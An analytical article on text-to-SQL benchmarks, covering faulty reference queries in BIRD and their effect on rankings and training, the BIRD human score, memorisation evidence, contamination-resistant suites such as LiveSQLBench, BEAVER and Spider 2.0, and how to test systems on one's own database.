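Faults in a benchmark can mislead anyone choosing between systems if they lower some systems' scores more than others. To test for this, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected the 48 in which they found a fault. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and for six questions they also changed the data. One of these six asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. Its reference query sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00", but no lap in the data was slow enough to expose the mistake, so the team added an imaginary driver with an eleven-minute lap.

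They then ran 16 openly available systems from the BIRD leaderboard on the old and new versions. The average score rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, but the changes were very uneven. These are the scores of eight systems, with their ranks in brackets, from the full results of Jin and colleagues:

| System | Original | Everything corrected | Only queries corrected, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
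| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9) | 56% (15) | 58% (15) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| CodeS | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

CHESS, which has GPT-4o draft several queries and picks one by testing them, gained most from the corrections. On 12 questions it went from wrong to right purely because the team had repaired the reference query, and in 11 of those cases its original query already matched the repaired one. CodeS, a fine-tuned model, did worse after them, partly because it had made the same mistakes as the annotators. MAC-SQL rose nine places in the ranking, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine.

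The 16 systems rank in a similar order on the 100 original questions and on the full development set (rank correlation 0.85), and Jin and colleagues take this to show that the sample is representative. The order on the original questions agrees poorly with the order on the corrected questions (0.32), which they take to show that faults distort the leaderboard.

The shifts of nine places are less dramatic than they sound, because a small change in score can move a system several places. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, even ignoring the grouping by database, and the systems ranked fifth to sixteenth on the original questions all scored between 56% and 65%. Two more correct answers would have moved MAC-SQL from fourteenth to joint ninth. GSR fell nine places even though its score went up.

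Changes in a single system's score are more reliable, since both versions share the same questions. CHESS gained 26 answers on corrected questions and lost four. Its total of 81 implies that it also lost three on questions nobody had corrected, presumably because its output varies from run to run. If no other changes cancelled out, the standard error of its gain is

```
gain = 26 − 7 = 19 questions
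SE   = √( 26 + 7 − 19² / 100 ) = 5.4 questions
```

CHESS would therefore gain between about 8 and 30 points on a fully corrected development set.

The correlations are also imprecise, because they rest on only 16 systems. The approximate 95% interval is 0.61 to 0.95 for the first and −0.2 to 0.7 for the second. They probably differ, so corrections seem to change the ranking more than sampling does. The true ranking is still unclear. When the team repaired only the reference queries, GSR came third instead of thirteenth. That ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one and, calculated from the published scores, about 0.39 with the original.

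One of the larger gaps on the corrected sample of 100 questions was GenaSQL's 12-point lead over OpenSearch-SQL when both used GPT-4o. Zhu, Choi and colleagues later tested both with GPT-5.2 on Arcwise-Plat-Full, which has all 498 corrected Mini-Dev questions, and OpenSearch-SQL came out ahead, with 88.2% to GenaSQL's 84.9%. The stronger model may suit OpenSearch-SQL better, or the first gap may have depended largely on which 100 questions were chosen.

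Wretblad and colleagues had found a similar change in rankings on the 106 bank questions in 2024. MAC-SQL was narrowly ahead on the original data, but after they corrected the reference queries, it tied for last place, behind GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt. They ran each system once, so small differences in score mean little.

### Training on corrected answers

Faulty labels do more damage when developers train on them. In reinforcement learning for text-to-SQL, a model writes many queries for each question and receives a reward whenever a query returns the same result as the reference query. If the reference query counts rows where it should count cards, training rewards the model for making the same mistake and withholds the reward when it gets the answer right.

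Zhu, Choi and colleagues, who include all four members of Jin's team, corrected about 2,500 randomly chosen questions from BIRD's training set to make BIRD-Platinum. At least two SQL experts worked on each question. They found faults in 61.1% of the questions and wrong reference queries in 52.1%. Of the first corrections, 16.2% failed the second expert's check. The kind of AI reviewer that had helped with Mini-Dev found only 24.5% of the faults in this set, which is another reason to think that the 52.8% for Mini-Dev is too low.

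The team then trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on each version of the data, with the same settings apart from the reward. The run on the original data used a refined reward, explained below, and the run on BIRD-Platinum used the ordinary one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the untrained model:

| Training data | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|
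| Original BIRD training set | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum | +7.2 | +5.0 |

Training on BIRD's own uncorrected data made the model worse, although that set is nearly four times as large as the corrected one. Omitting `DISTINCT` explains some of this. A model trained on the uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in five of 30 problems that needed it.

Even with corrected reference answers, a wrong query can return the right result by luck. A program that checks whether two queries are equivalent rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward during a trial run. The team therefore reduced the reward for such queries and penalised the model for failing to restate and check each hint. On BIRD-Platinum, these changes added another 2.8 and 3.8 points. With the refined reward in both runs, the corrected data therefore added about 17 and 14 points.

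The finished system, ReViSQL, scored 93.8% on Arcwise-Plat-Full with a single attempt per question. On Arcwise-Plat-SQL it scored 91.4% with one attempt and 93.0% when it generated 16 queries and kept the most common result. Zhu and colleagues report scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Dave and colleagues give ReViSQL 93.2%, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the work, in which the ReViSQL team trained a 235-billion-parameter model on a first edition of the corrected data.

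The same researchers corrected the training questions and finished correcting the test questions, so ReViSQL may have learned their way of handling ties, duplicates and empty values along with better SQL. That cannot explain all of the improvement, because another model trained on BIRD-Platinum beat its counterpart trained on the original data by 12 to 14 points on two versions of Spider 2.0, which has different annotators.

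### The human score as a yardstick

ReViSQL's results exceed BIRD's human score of 92.96%, but on the harder version its 93.0% is higher by less than one question out of 498. The 95% interval for that 93.0% runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, and would be wider if it accounted for the grouping of questions by database. Zhu, Choi and colleagues accordingly speak of matching a human "proxy".

The human score is a loose proxy because people and ReViSQL were scored on different questions. The human score comes from the 1,789 questions in BIRD's hidden test set, with the original reference queries, while ReViSQL's comes from 498 corrected questions in the development set. Even a single system's scores on BIRD's test and development sets can differ by eight points.

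The human score also measures agreement with BIRD's conventions, including its mistakes. Nobody has published an audit of the hidden test set, but if it is as faulty as the training questions, 52.1% of its reference queries return a wrong result. The annotators disagreed with the reference queries on only 7% of the questions, so in that case they would have given the same wrong answer as the reference query on at least 45% of the questions. That is quite possible, since they belonged to the team that wrote those queries.

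The same people might score higher on a corrected set because the questions are clearer, or lower because their shared habits would no longer earn points. To find out, several analysts who have never worked on BIRD could answer the 498 corrected questions with the same hints that ReViSQL received. Until then, ReViSQL's score shows that a model can agree with careful experts on about 93% of these questions, which is impressive whether or not people would match it.

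### Memorised mistakes and natural slips

A model that repeats an annotator's mistake looks as if it had seen the reference answers. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues, describes four questions, including the one about French cards, for which OpenSearch-SQL and BIRD's annotators had both left out `DISTINCT`. OpenSearch-SQL's answers to all four counted as correct until the team repaired the reference queries.

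Memorization is one explanation, but forgetting that a join repeats rows is among the most common SQL errors, and a model can make it as easily as a person. The hint may also have encouraged the error. For the French cards, it defines the percentage as one `COUNT` divided by another, with no mention of duplicates.

The system may instead have picked up the habit from BIRD's training set, whose queries often have the same fault. OpenSearch-SQL puts similar solved examples from the training data into its prompt. CHESS, which uses no such examples, was marked wrong on all four questions under the old answer key and right under the new one. Both systems ran on versions of GPT-4o, so if that model had memorised the four faulty queries, one might expect CHESS to have repeated them too. This comparison suggests a learned habit rather than memorisation, but it doesn't prove it, because the two systems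 differ in other ways.

How much a repeated mistake reveals depends on how likely the model was to make it anyway:

```
strength of evidence = chance of the mistake if the model memorised the query
                       / chance of the mistake if it did not
```

Suppose that 40% of models would omit `DISTINCT` without ever having seen the benchmark. A model's omission then raises the odds of memorisation by a factor of at most 2.5. Four omissions are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because a model that omits `DISTINCT` once tends to omit it every time.

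Repeating an arbitrary mistake is much stronger evidence that a model has seen the reference answer. One question in BIRD's training set asks about users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query filters for more than 10. Hardly anyone would write 10 by chance. If one in a thousand models that hadn't seen the answer did, then a model's writing 10 would raise the odds that it had seen the answer by a factor of up to 1,000.

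This also helps interpret the test by Memon and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with BIRD's old results more often than with the corrected ones. Sorting those agreements into natural and arbitrary mistakes would be more informative than counting them all together. To test the natural ones, a researcher could write new questions that need `DISTINCT`, on databases the model has never seen. If the model leaves it out just as often there, its natural mistakes on BIRD are not evidence of memorisation.

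## Benchmarks built on unseen databases

A model can't have memorized answers about a database that nobody has published. Benchmark designers try to prevent memorization by withholding answers, locking files, writing new databases, replacing them regularly, borrowing private ones, or renaming the tables and columns of old ones. Each method prevents only some of the overlap between test and training data.

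Three recent suites show how this works in practice. BIRD's creators release new databases and questions in stages, as they explain on the website for BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025). Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *BEAVER*, used the private data warehouses of three organisations. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spider 2.0*, collected large databases of the kind that businesses use. The column for Spider 2.0 describes Snow, its most widely used version, which runs on the cloud database service Snowflake:

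| | LiveSQLBench | BEAVER | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | May 2025 | September 2024 | November 2024 |
| Questions | 1,350 in three releases | 9,128 | 547 |
| Databases | 58 | 8 | 152 |
| Columns per database | about 127, or 1,000 in the large release | 869 | 812 |
| Origin of the data | Regularly updated data files | Private | Mostly public |
| Best score | 41.6% on the first two releases (March 2026) | 11.4% (2026) | 96.7% (May 2026) |

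The Spider 2.0 score comes from a copy of the leaderboard in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026). The best scores for LiveSQLBench and BEAVER predate the strongest current models.

### Hidden answers and locked files

A hidden test set like BIRD's prevents the most damaging overlap, where a model has trained on a test question together with its reference query. But the organisers still have to give the questions to the systems they test. BIRD's leaderboard lists test scores for GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which run on their makers' servers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must have received the hidden questions and schemas, though the organisers could have kept the reference queries private. Whether a provider may keep or train on such requests depends on its terms, and outsiders cannot check what it does.

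The BIRD team publishes the questions for some newer benchmarks, including *BIRD-CRITIC* (2025) and *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), but sends the solutions by e-mail on request. According to the *BIRD-CRITIC* page, this helps to prevent automated crawling, but anyone who receives the solutions can still post them online.

Encryption also prevents accidental collection. Ranaldi and colleagues encrypted the files of Termite, their comparison set for Spider, and printed the password in a footnote of their paper. Any researcher can open the files, but search engines and crawlers get only scrambled text. Encryption does not stop a developer who wants the data, or a user who uploads an unlocked copy.

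In December 2024, the Spider 2.0 team released every question and the expected results so that researchers could score their own systems, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2024). The team published only some of the reference queries. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture* puts the number at 120, and *Argo-Bench* (2026) puts it at 276. The team asks developers not to fine-tune on these queries but cannot enforce this. Developers can also adjust a system until its output matches the published results, which raises the score even if the underlying model was never trained on the benchmark.

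### New databases and regular renewal

Writing a database from scratch, as Ranaldi and colleagues did for Termite, keeps its schema, contents and questions out of earlier training data. But that training data will still contain common query patterns and subjects. A new flights database, for example, will probably have airports, airlines and flight numbers, like the old ones. Invented data also tend to be cleaner than real data.

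Databases are no longer unseen once a model has trained on them, so the BIRD team keeps adding new ones. It released 18 databases with 270 tasks in May 2025, 22 with 600 tasks in September 2025, and 18 much larger ones with 480 tasks in March 2026. The team plans to split each release into an open part and a hidden part, with the hidden part becoming the open part of the next release. It has also announced 50 new databases per release, more than twice as many as in any release so far.

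The tasks also differ from BIRD's. Of the first 270, 90 change the database instead of only reading it, for example by updating rows or creating a table. Instead of a hint for each question, the model gets a knowledge base whose entries depend on one another. In one example from *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the meaning of "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other quantities, so a model has to trace these dependencies before it can write the query.

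In the March 2026 release, the team also began changing some business rules between versions, so a model that relies on an old rule will get the wrong result. This tests whether the model uses the information it is given, even if it has seen the database before.

The team calls LiveSQLBench "contamination-free", but this can be true only for models trained before a release. Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the ranking on the first two releases, came out in early 2026, months after both were public. The source data may be older than the releases. On its website, the team says the databases come from "regularly updated CSV datasets" but does not name the datasets or say what share was already public.

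### Private data in BEAVER

Private data protect best against contamination, because neither the tables nor the questions were on the web before publication. BEAVER's data come from an academic institution, a research laboratory and a residential facility, and cover subjects such as courses and buildings, the machines in a computing cluster, and residents' parcels. None of the three is a typical company, but their databases share many features of company data, such as cryptic names and missing foreign keys.

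Security rules limited Chen and colleagues to one month of query logs and reports, from which they obtained 254 usable queries. The other 8,874, or 97% of the benchmark, are synthetic. They extracted 594 templates from the real queries and had GPT-5.2 fill them with real tables and columns and combine them into longer queries. Six database administrators and six graduate students then checked the results. ReFoRCE, which explores the columns and chooses among several candidate queries by voting, averaged 8.2% on the real queries and 9.5% on the synthetic ones across seven models. The synthetic queries therefore seem about as hard as the real ones, although similar scores do not prove that the two sets cover the same kinds of requests.

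The mix of questions is also uneven. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports 5,787 development questions for the academic warehouse, which would be almost three-quarters of all public questions. A BEAVER score therefore depends heavily on how well a system handles that warehouse.

Some private data also have public counterparts. In one of BEAVER's examples, the system has to discover that "Stata building" is stored under the key 32. The Stata Center is a well-known MIT building, numbered 32 on the campus map, so a model could know the key without looking it up in the database.

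Most of BEAVER is no longer private, so models could be trained on it. Its website lists 7,978 of the 9,128 queries as public and the other 1,150 as a hidden test set. Users must accept conditions before downloading the questions, according to the *Dataset Card for beaver-query*. The team anonymised individual values in the released tables and queries, but a model trained on the release could still learn the schemas and most of the answers.

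### Public data in Spider 2.0

Lei and colleagues gathered 1,021 complex SQL queries from tutorials and forums and kept 547. To prevent leakage, annotators changed conditions, calculations or the form of the answer in 84.2% of the examples, and changed or extended the meaning in 42%. For instance, a query about the order of page views became one about the rate at which visitors moved from one page to another. These changes prevent a model from answering by repeating the tutorial's query word for word, but a model that has memorized the tutorial can still reproduce its choice of tables and much of its structure.

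The databases are mostly public too. *Argo-Bench* traced the source behind every question in Spider 2.0-Snow:

| Source of the database | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public data on Google's BigQuery service, from Google | 341 | 62.3% |
| Public data on BigQuery, from third parties | 39 | 7.1% |
| Local SQLite files | 135 | 24.7% |
| Snowflake Marketplace, a catalogue of shared datasets | 18 | 3.3% |
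| Other | 14 | 2.6% |

The third-party data include cancer genomics and a record of activity on GitHub. Spider 2.0 tests whether a system can handle business-sized databases and the SQL that analysts write for them, but models could have seen its data before.

The average of 812 columns is probably far higher than the number of distinct columns a system has to understand. *Argo-Bench* found that many of the tables are pieces of one larger table, which a provider may split by day, for example, and the pieces usually have the same columns. Most answers also need only a few tables.

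### Renamed and altered copies

A cheaper option is to change a known benchmark so that its stored queries no longer run. *BIRD Obfuscation* does this with 69 of BIRD's databases. It provides four versions with the same rows:

| | No false data | With false data |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Translated names | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The translated versions give the tables and columns French, German, Spanish or Chinese (in Latin letters) names. About 14 databases keep their English names in all four versions, so any change in accuracy on them when the others are translated shows how much scores vary by chance. The false data consist of 1,486 extra columns and 162 extra tables with plausible names and slightly wrong contents, which can mislead a system that explores the database.

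A lower score could reflect either memorisation or harder names, as with Dr.Spider's abbreviated schemas, so clear English synonyms would be a fairer test. Because the rows are unchanged, a model that can look at the data may also recognise the database from its contents.

Renaming also leaves the structure of each query intact. *DatalogBench* (2026) adapts public programs in another query language, renames their parts and generates new input data. It then checks models' answers for names that appear only in the original programs. *DatalogBench* describes this check as a diagnostic, not a guarantee, because it cannot detect whether a model remembers a program's structure.

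### Why a lower score does not measure contamination

Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 71% on BIRD's hidden test set and 39.4% on the first two releases of LiveSQLBench. The two benchmarks differ in their databases, questions, hints and SQL dialect, so the gap of more than 30 points cannot be attributed to familiarity with BIRD alone. BIRD mainly uses SQLite, a simple database system, while LiveSQLBench uses PostgreSQL and includes tasks that modify the data.

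LiveSQLBench's own scores show how much such changes can matter. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 47.78% of the first release correctly and 31.15% of the first two combined. If the combined figure includes the same first result, its score on the second release was:

```
First release:    0.4778 × 270 = 129 tasks
Both releases:    0.3115 × 870 = 271 tasks
Second release:   (271 − 129) / 600 = 23.7%
```

The model dates from January 2025, before either release, so it cannot have trained on the tasks in either. Its score still fell by half from the first release to the second. The BIRD team says the second release has messier databases and more natural questions that need more reasoning, and these differences are enough to explain the drop.

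Changing the form of the questions can also lower scores. Huo and colleagues used LiveSQLBench's tasks to build BIRD-INTERACT, in which the system has to ask a simulated user to clarify a deliberately vague request and then answer a related second one. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of these tasks in a fixed conversation and 17% when it could decide when to ask and when to explore, compared with 31.15% on LiveSQLBench.

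Results on BEAVER support the same conclusion. ReFoRCE's accuracy, averaged over the models, was 32.0% on short queries that need local knowledge but only 7.2% on complex queries that don't. Both groups of queries use the same private databases, so familiarity with the databases can't explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues also gave the systems the correct tables, join columns and column matches for each question, which is more than a model would get from remembering the schema. With this information, ReFoRCE's average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. More than four-fifths of the answers were still wrong, so unfamiliar tables explain only a small part of BEAVER's difficulty.

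The questions also differ in how much of the query they state. Jain (2026), in *Tursio Database Search*, divided the length of each query by the length of its question. The ratio is close to 1 for most of BIRD, whose questions state nearly everything in the query. On BEAVER, it reaches 5 for the academic warehouse and 55 for the research laboratory's databases. Questions that leave out so much of the query would be hard on any database.

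Comparing one method's scores on two benchmarks can mislead if the underlying model differs. Chen and colleagues contrast ReFoRCE's 11.4% on BEAVER with its 62.9% on Spider 2.0. The BEAVER result used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while XLANG Lab's leaderboard lists the Spider 2.0 result under OpenAI's o3. On that leaderboard, ReFoRCE's score ranges from 31.26% to 62.89% depending on the model.

### A comparison that would isolate contamination

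Measuring contamination requires two sets of equally hard databases, one published and one not, and models trained before and after publication. The following scores are invented:

| | Published databases | Unpublished databases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model trained after publication | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

The older model has seen neither set, so its gap of 5 points shows that the published databases are slightly easier. The newer model is better at both, and its gain of 15 points on the unpublished databases reflects general progress. Its gap is 7 points wider than the older model's:

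```
effect of publication = (82 − 70) − (60 − 55) = 7 points
```

This calculation assumes that general progress would have raised both scores by the same amount. That assumption can fail if one score is close to 100%, or if the newer model has improved at something that only one set requires. It is safer with several models from each period and with sets on which the older models score about the same.

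The best way to get equally hard sets is to create all the databases first and choose at random which to publish. With existing databases, a researcher would have to match the sets on subject, number of tables and columns, clarity of names, documentation and SQL dialect. Subject matters because a newer model may know more about medicine, for example.

The questions should also come from the same templates. A researcher could fill the patterns of the published queries with tables from both sets, then have the same people write all the questions. Because these questions are new, a wider gap would show the benefit of knowing the schema or the data. Testing the original published questions as well would show whether the newer model gains even more on them, as it would if it had memorised the reference queries.

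The number of databases limits what such a study can detect. Suppose that the newer model's gain varies between databases with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 databases in each set, the standard error of the effect is

```
SE = √( 8² / 20 + 8² / 20 ) = 2.5 points
```

A 7-point effect would then be clear. With only five databases in each set, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the same effect could easily be due to chance.

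Earlier studies used parts of this design. Ranaldi and colleagues matched new databases to Spider's, and Safarzadeh and colleagues compared suites of different ages, but neither tested a model from before Spider's release in 2018. No model from that time writes SQL well enough for this test. LiveSQLBench would suit the design better than Spider, because capable models such as o3-mini predate its first release and its hidden databases could serve as the unpublished set. Researchers would have to run the older models before their providers withdraw them.

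### What protection costs

Outsiders can't audit the hidden parts of a benchmark. Jin and colleagues could audit less than a quarter of Spider 2.0-Snow because the other reference queries were not public. The same applies to BEAVER's 1,150 hidden questions and BIRD's test set, unless the organisers give reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement.

Testing also exposes private material to the companies that run the models, and building the benchmark can too. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 table and column names and some stored values so that it could draft BEAVER's synthetic queries. An organisation can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines, but then it learns nothing about the closed models that lead most rankings.

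Renewing a benchmark makes its scores hard to compare over time. The LiveSQLBench website ranks models only if they have results on every release the reader selects, which is fair but requires running old models on each new release. This can be inexpensive, since at the reported ten cents per task, running Claude Opus 4.6 on all 870 tasks in the first two releases costs about 86 dollars. The harder problem is that providers withdraw old models.

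A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. The version of BEAVER in *SQL Schema Retrieval* has 463 tables and 209 questions, a small fraction of the current benchmark. Spider 2.0 originally had one reference query per question. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) explains that as more teams submitted solutions, the organisers found that many questions have several valid answers with different results, so they keep updating the scoring. The system Native mini scores 90.31% on XLANG Lab's website and 96.53% in the May 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The published figures do not show how much of the difference comes from a better system and how much from different scoring.

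Data on a live service can change as well, while the stored answers stay the same. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, a company post from 2026, examined 32 Spider 2.0-Snow questions on which a system's result did not match the stored one:

| Cause, according to Emergence AI | Questions |
|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 |
| BigQuery and Snowflake behave differently | 5 |
| The provider had withdrawn the data | 3 |
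| The query was wrong | 4 |

A total in a cancer database had risen from 3,373 to 3,377, and a home price index had risen from 6.55 to 6.8. A correct query run on the current data would be marked wrong on both questions.

Other sources describe the general problem but do not confirm these counts. Lei and colleagues write that some of Spider 2.0's tables change daily. XLANG Lab warns that scores may shift, but attributes this to corrections in the scoring. *Argo-Bench* reports that 180 of the tasks Lei and colleagues assign to Snowflake use data copied from BigQuery. A copy changes only when someone refreshes it, so some of the apparent drift could be a difference between the original data and a copy made at another time. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the count, and its staff had an interest in blaming the benchmark for mismatches.

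If all 28 problems that Emergence AI attributes to the benchmark were unavoidable, no system could score above 519 out of 547, or 94.9%. But the two leading systems had passed 96% by May 2026. Some of the problems may have been temporary, or the organisers may have updated the answers. The developers may also have tuned their systems to the published results. Emergence AI found one query that contained hard-coded values instead of calculating them from the data. Because the expected results have been public since 2024, a score this high is weak evidence of how a system would perform on a new business database.

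Drift is easy to miss because queries still run. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models on live online tools instead of databases, repeated 938 recorded requests and got an identical result for only 33%. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because something had broken or disappeared. The benchmark therefore scores models against saved responses.

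A text-to-SQL benchmark can do the same by storing a dated copy of its databases, if their size and licences allow it. Emergence AI instead removed the 23 questions with changed or missing data from its own version, Spider2-E. The remaining 524 questions are more stable for now, but any live data behind them can still change.

### Testing on one's own database

A team choosing a system for its own data needs to know how well it answers that team's questions. This is easier to measure than general ability, and a private test set can be quite small:

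1. Collect questions that staff have really asked, including some that the data cannot answer. If only old queries survive, a tool such as *BenchPress* can have a language model draft a question for each, which people who know the data then correct.
2. Save a dated copy of the database and run every test on it, using the same database software as in daily work.
3. Have two people write each reference query independently and discuss any disagreement. Where a question has several reasonable answers, store them all. The open toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues accepts several reference queries per question and can allow extra columns, so a "list of customers" may contain names, customer numbers or both.
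4. Remove personal data, and check whether the model's provider may store or train on the requests. Send it the questions and schema but never the reference queries. If the terms are unacceptable, test models that run locally.
5. Set aside a third of the questions until the end. Use the rest to adjust prompts and documentation, and give each system only the information it will have in daily use.
6. Report accuracy for each type of question and weight the types by how often staff ask them. *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026) describes a platform that scores query types separately and offers a set of questions matched to the mix of queries in real use.
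7. Read every failure on the adjustment questions, and a sample of the successes, to find out whether the query, the question or the reference answer is wrong. Correct the test set and rerun all the systems on it.

The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If exactly one of two systems is right on a fifth of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2 / *n*). With 100 questions, this is 4.5 percentage points, so a lead of less than about nine points could be due to chance. With 300 questions, the same is true of a lead of less than about five points. *Beyond the Harness* tested 300 BEAVER questions and found that this was too few to detect the small differences between its methods. When two systems score that closely, price, speed and the seriousness of their mistakes are better reasons to choose one.
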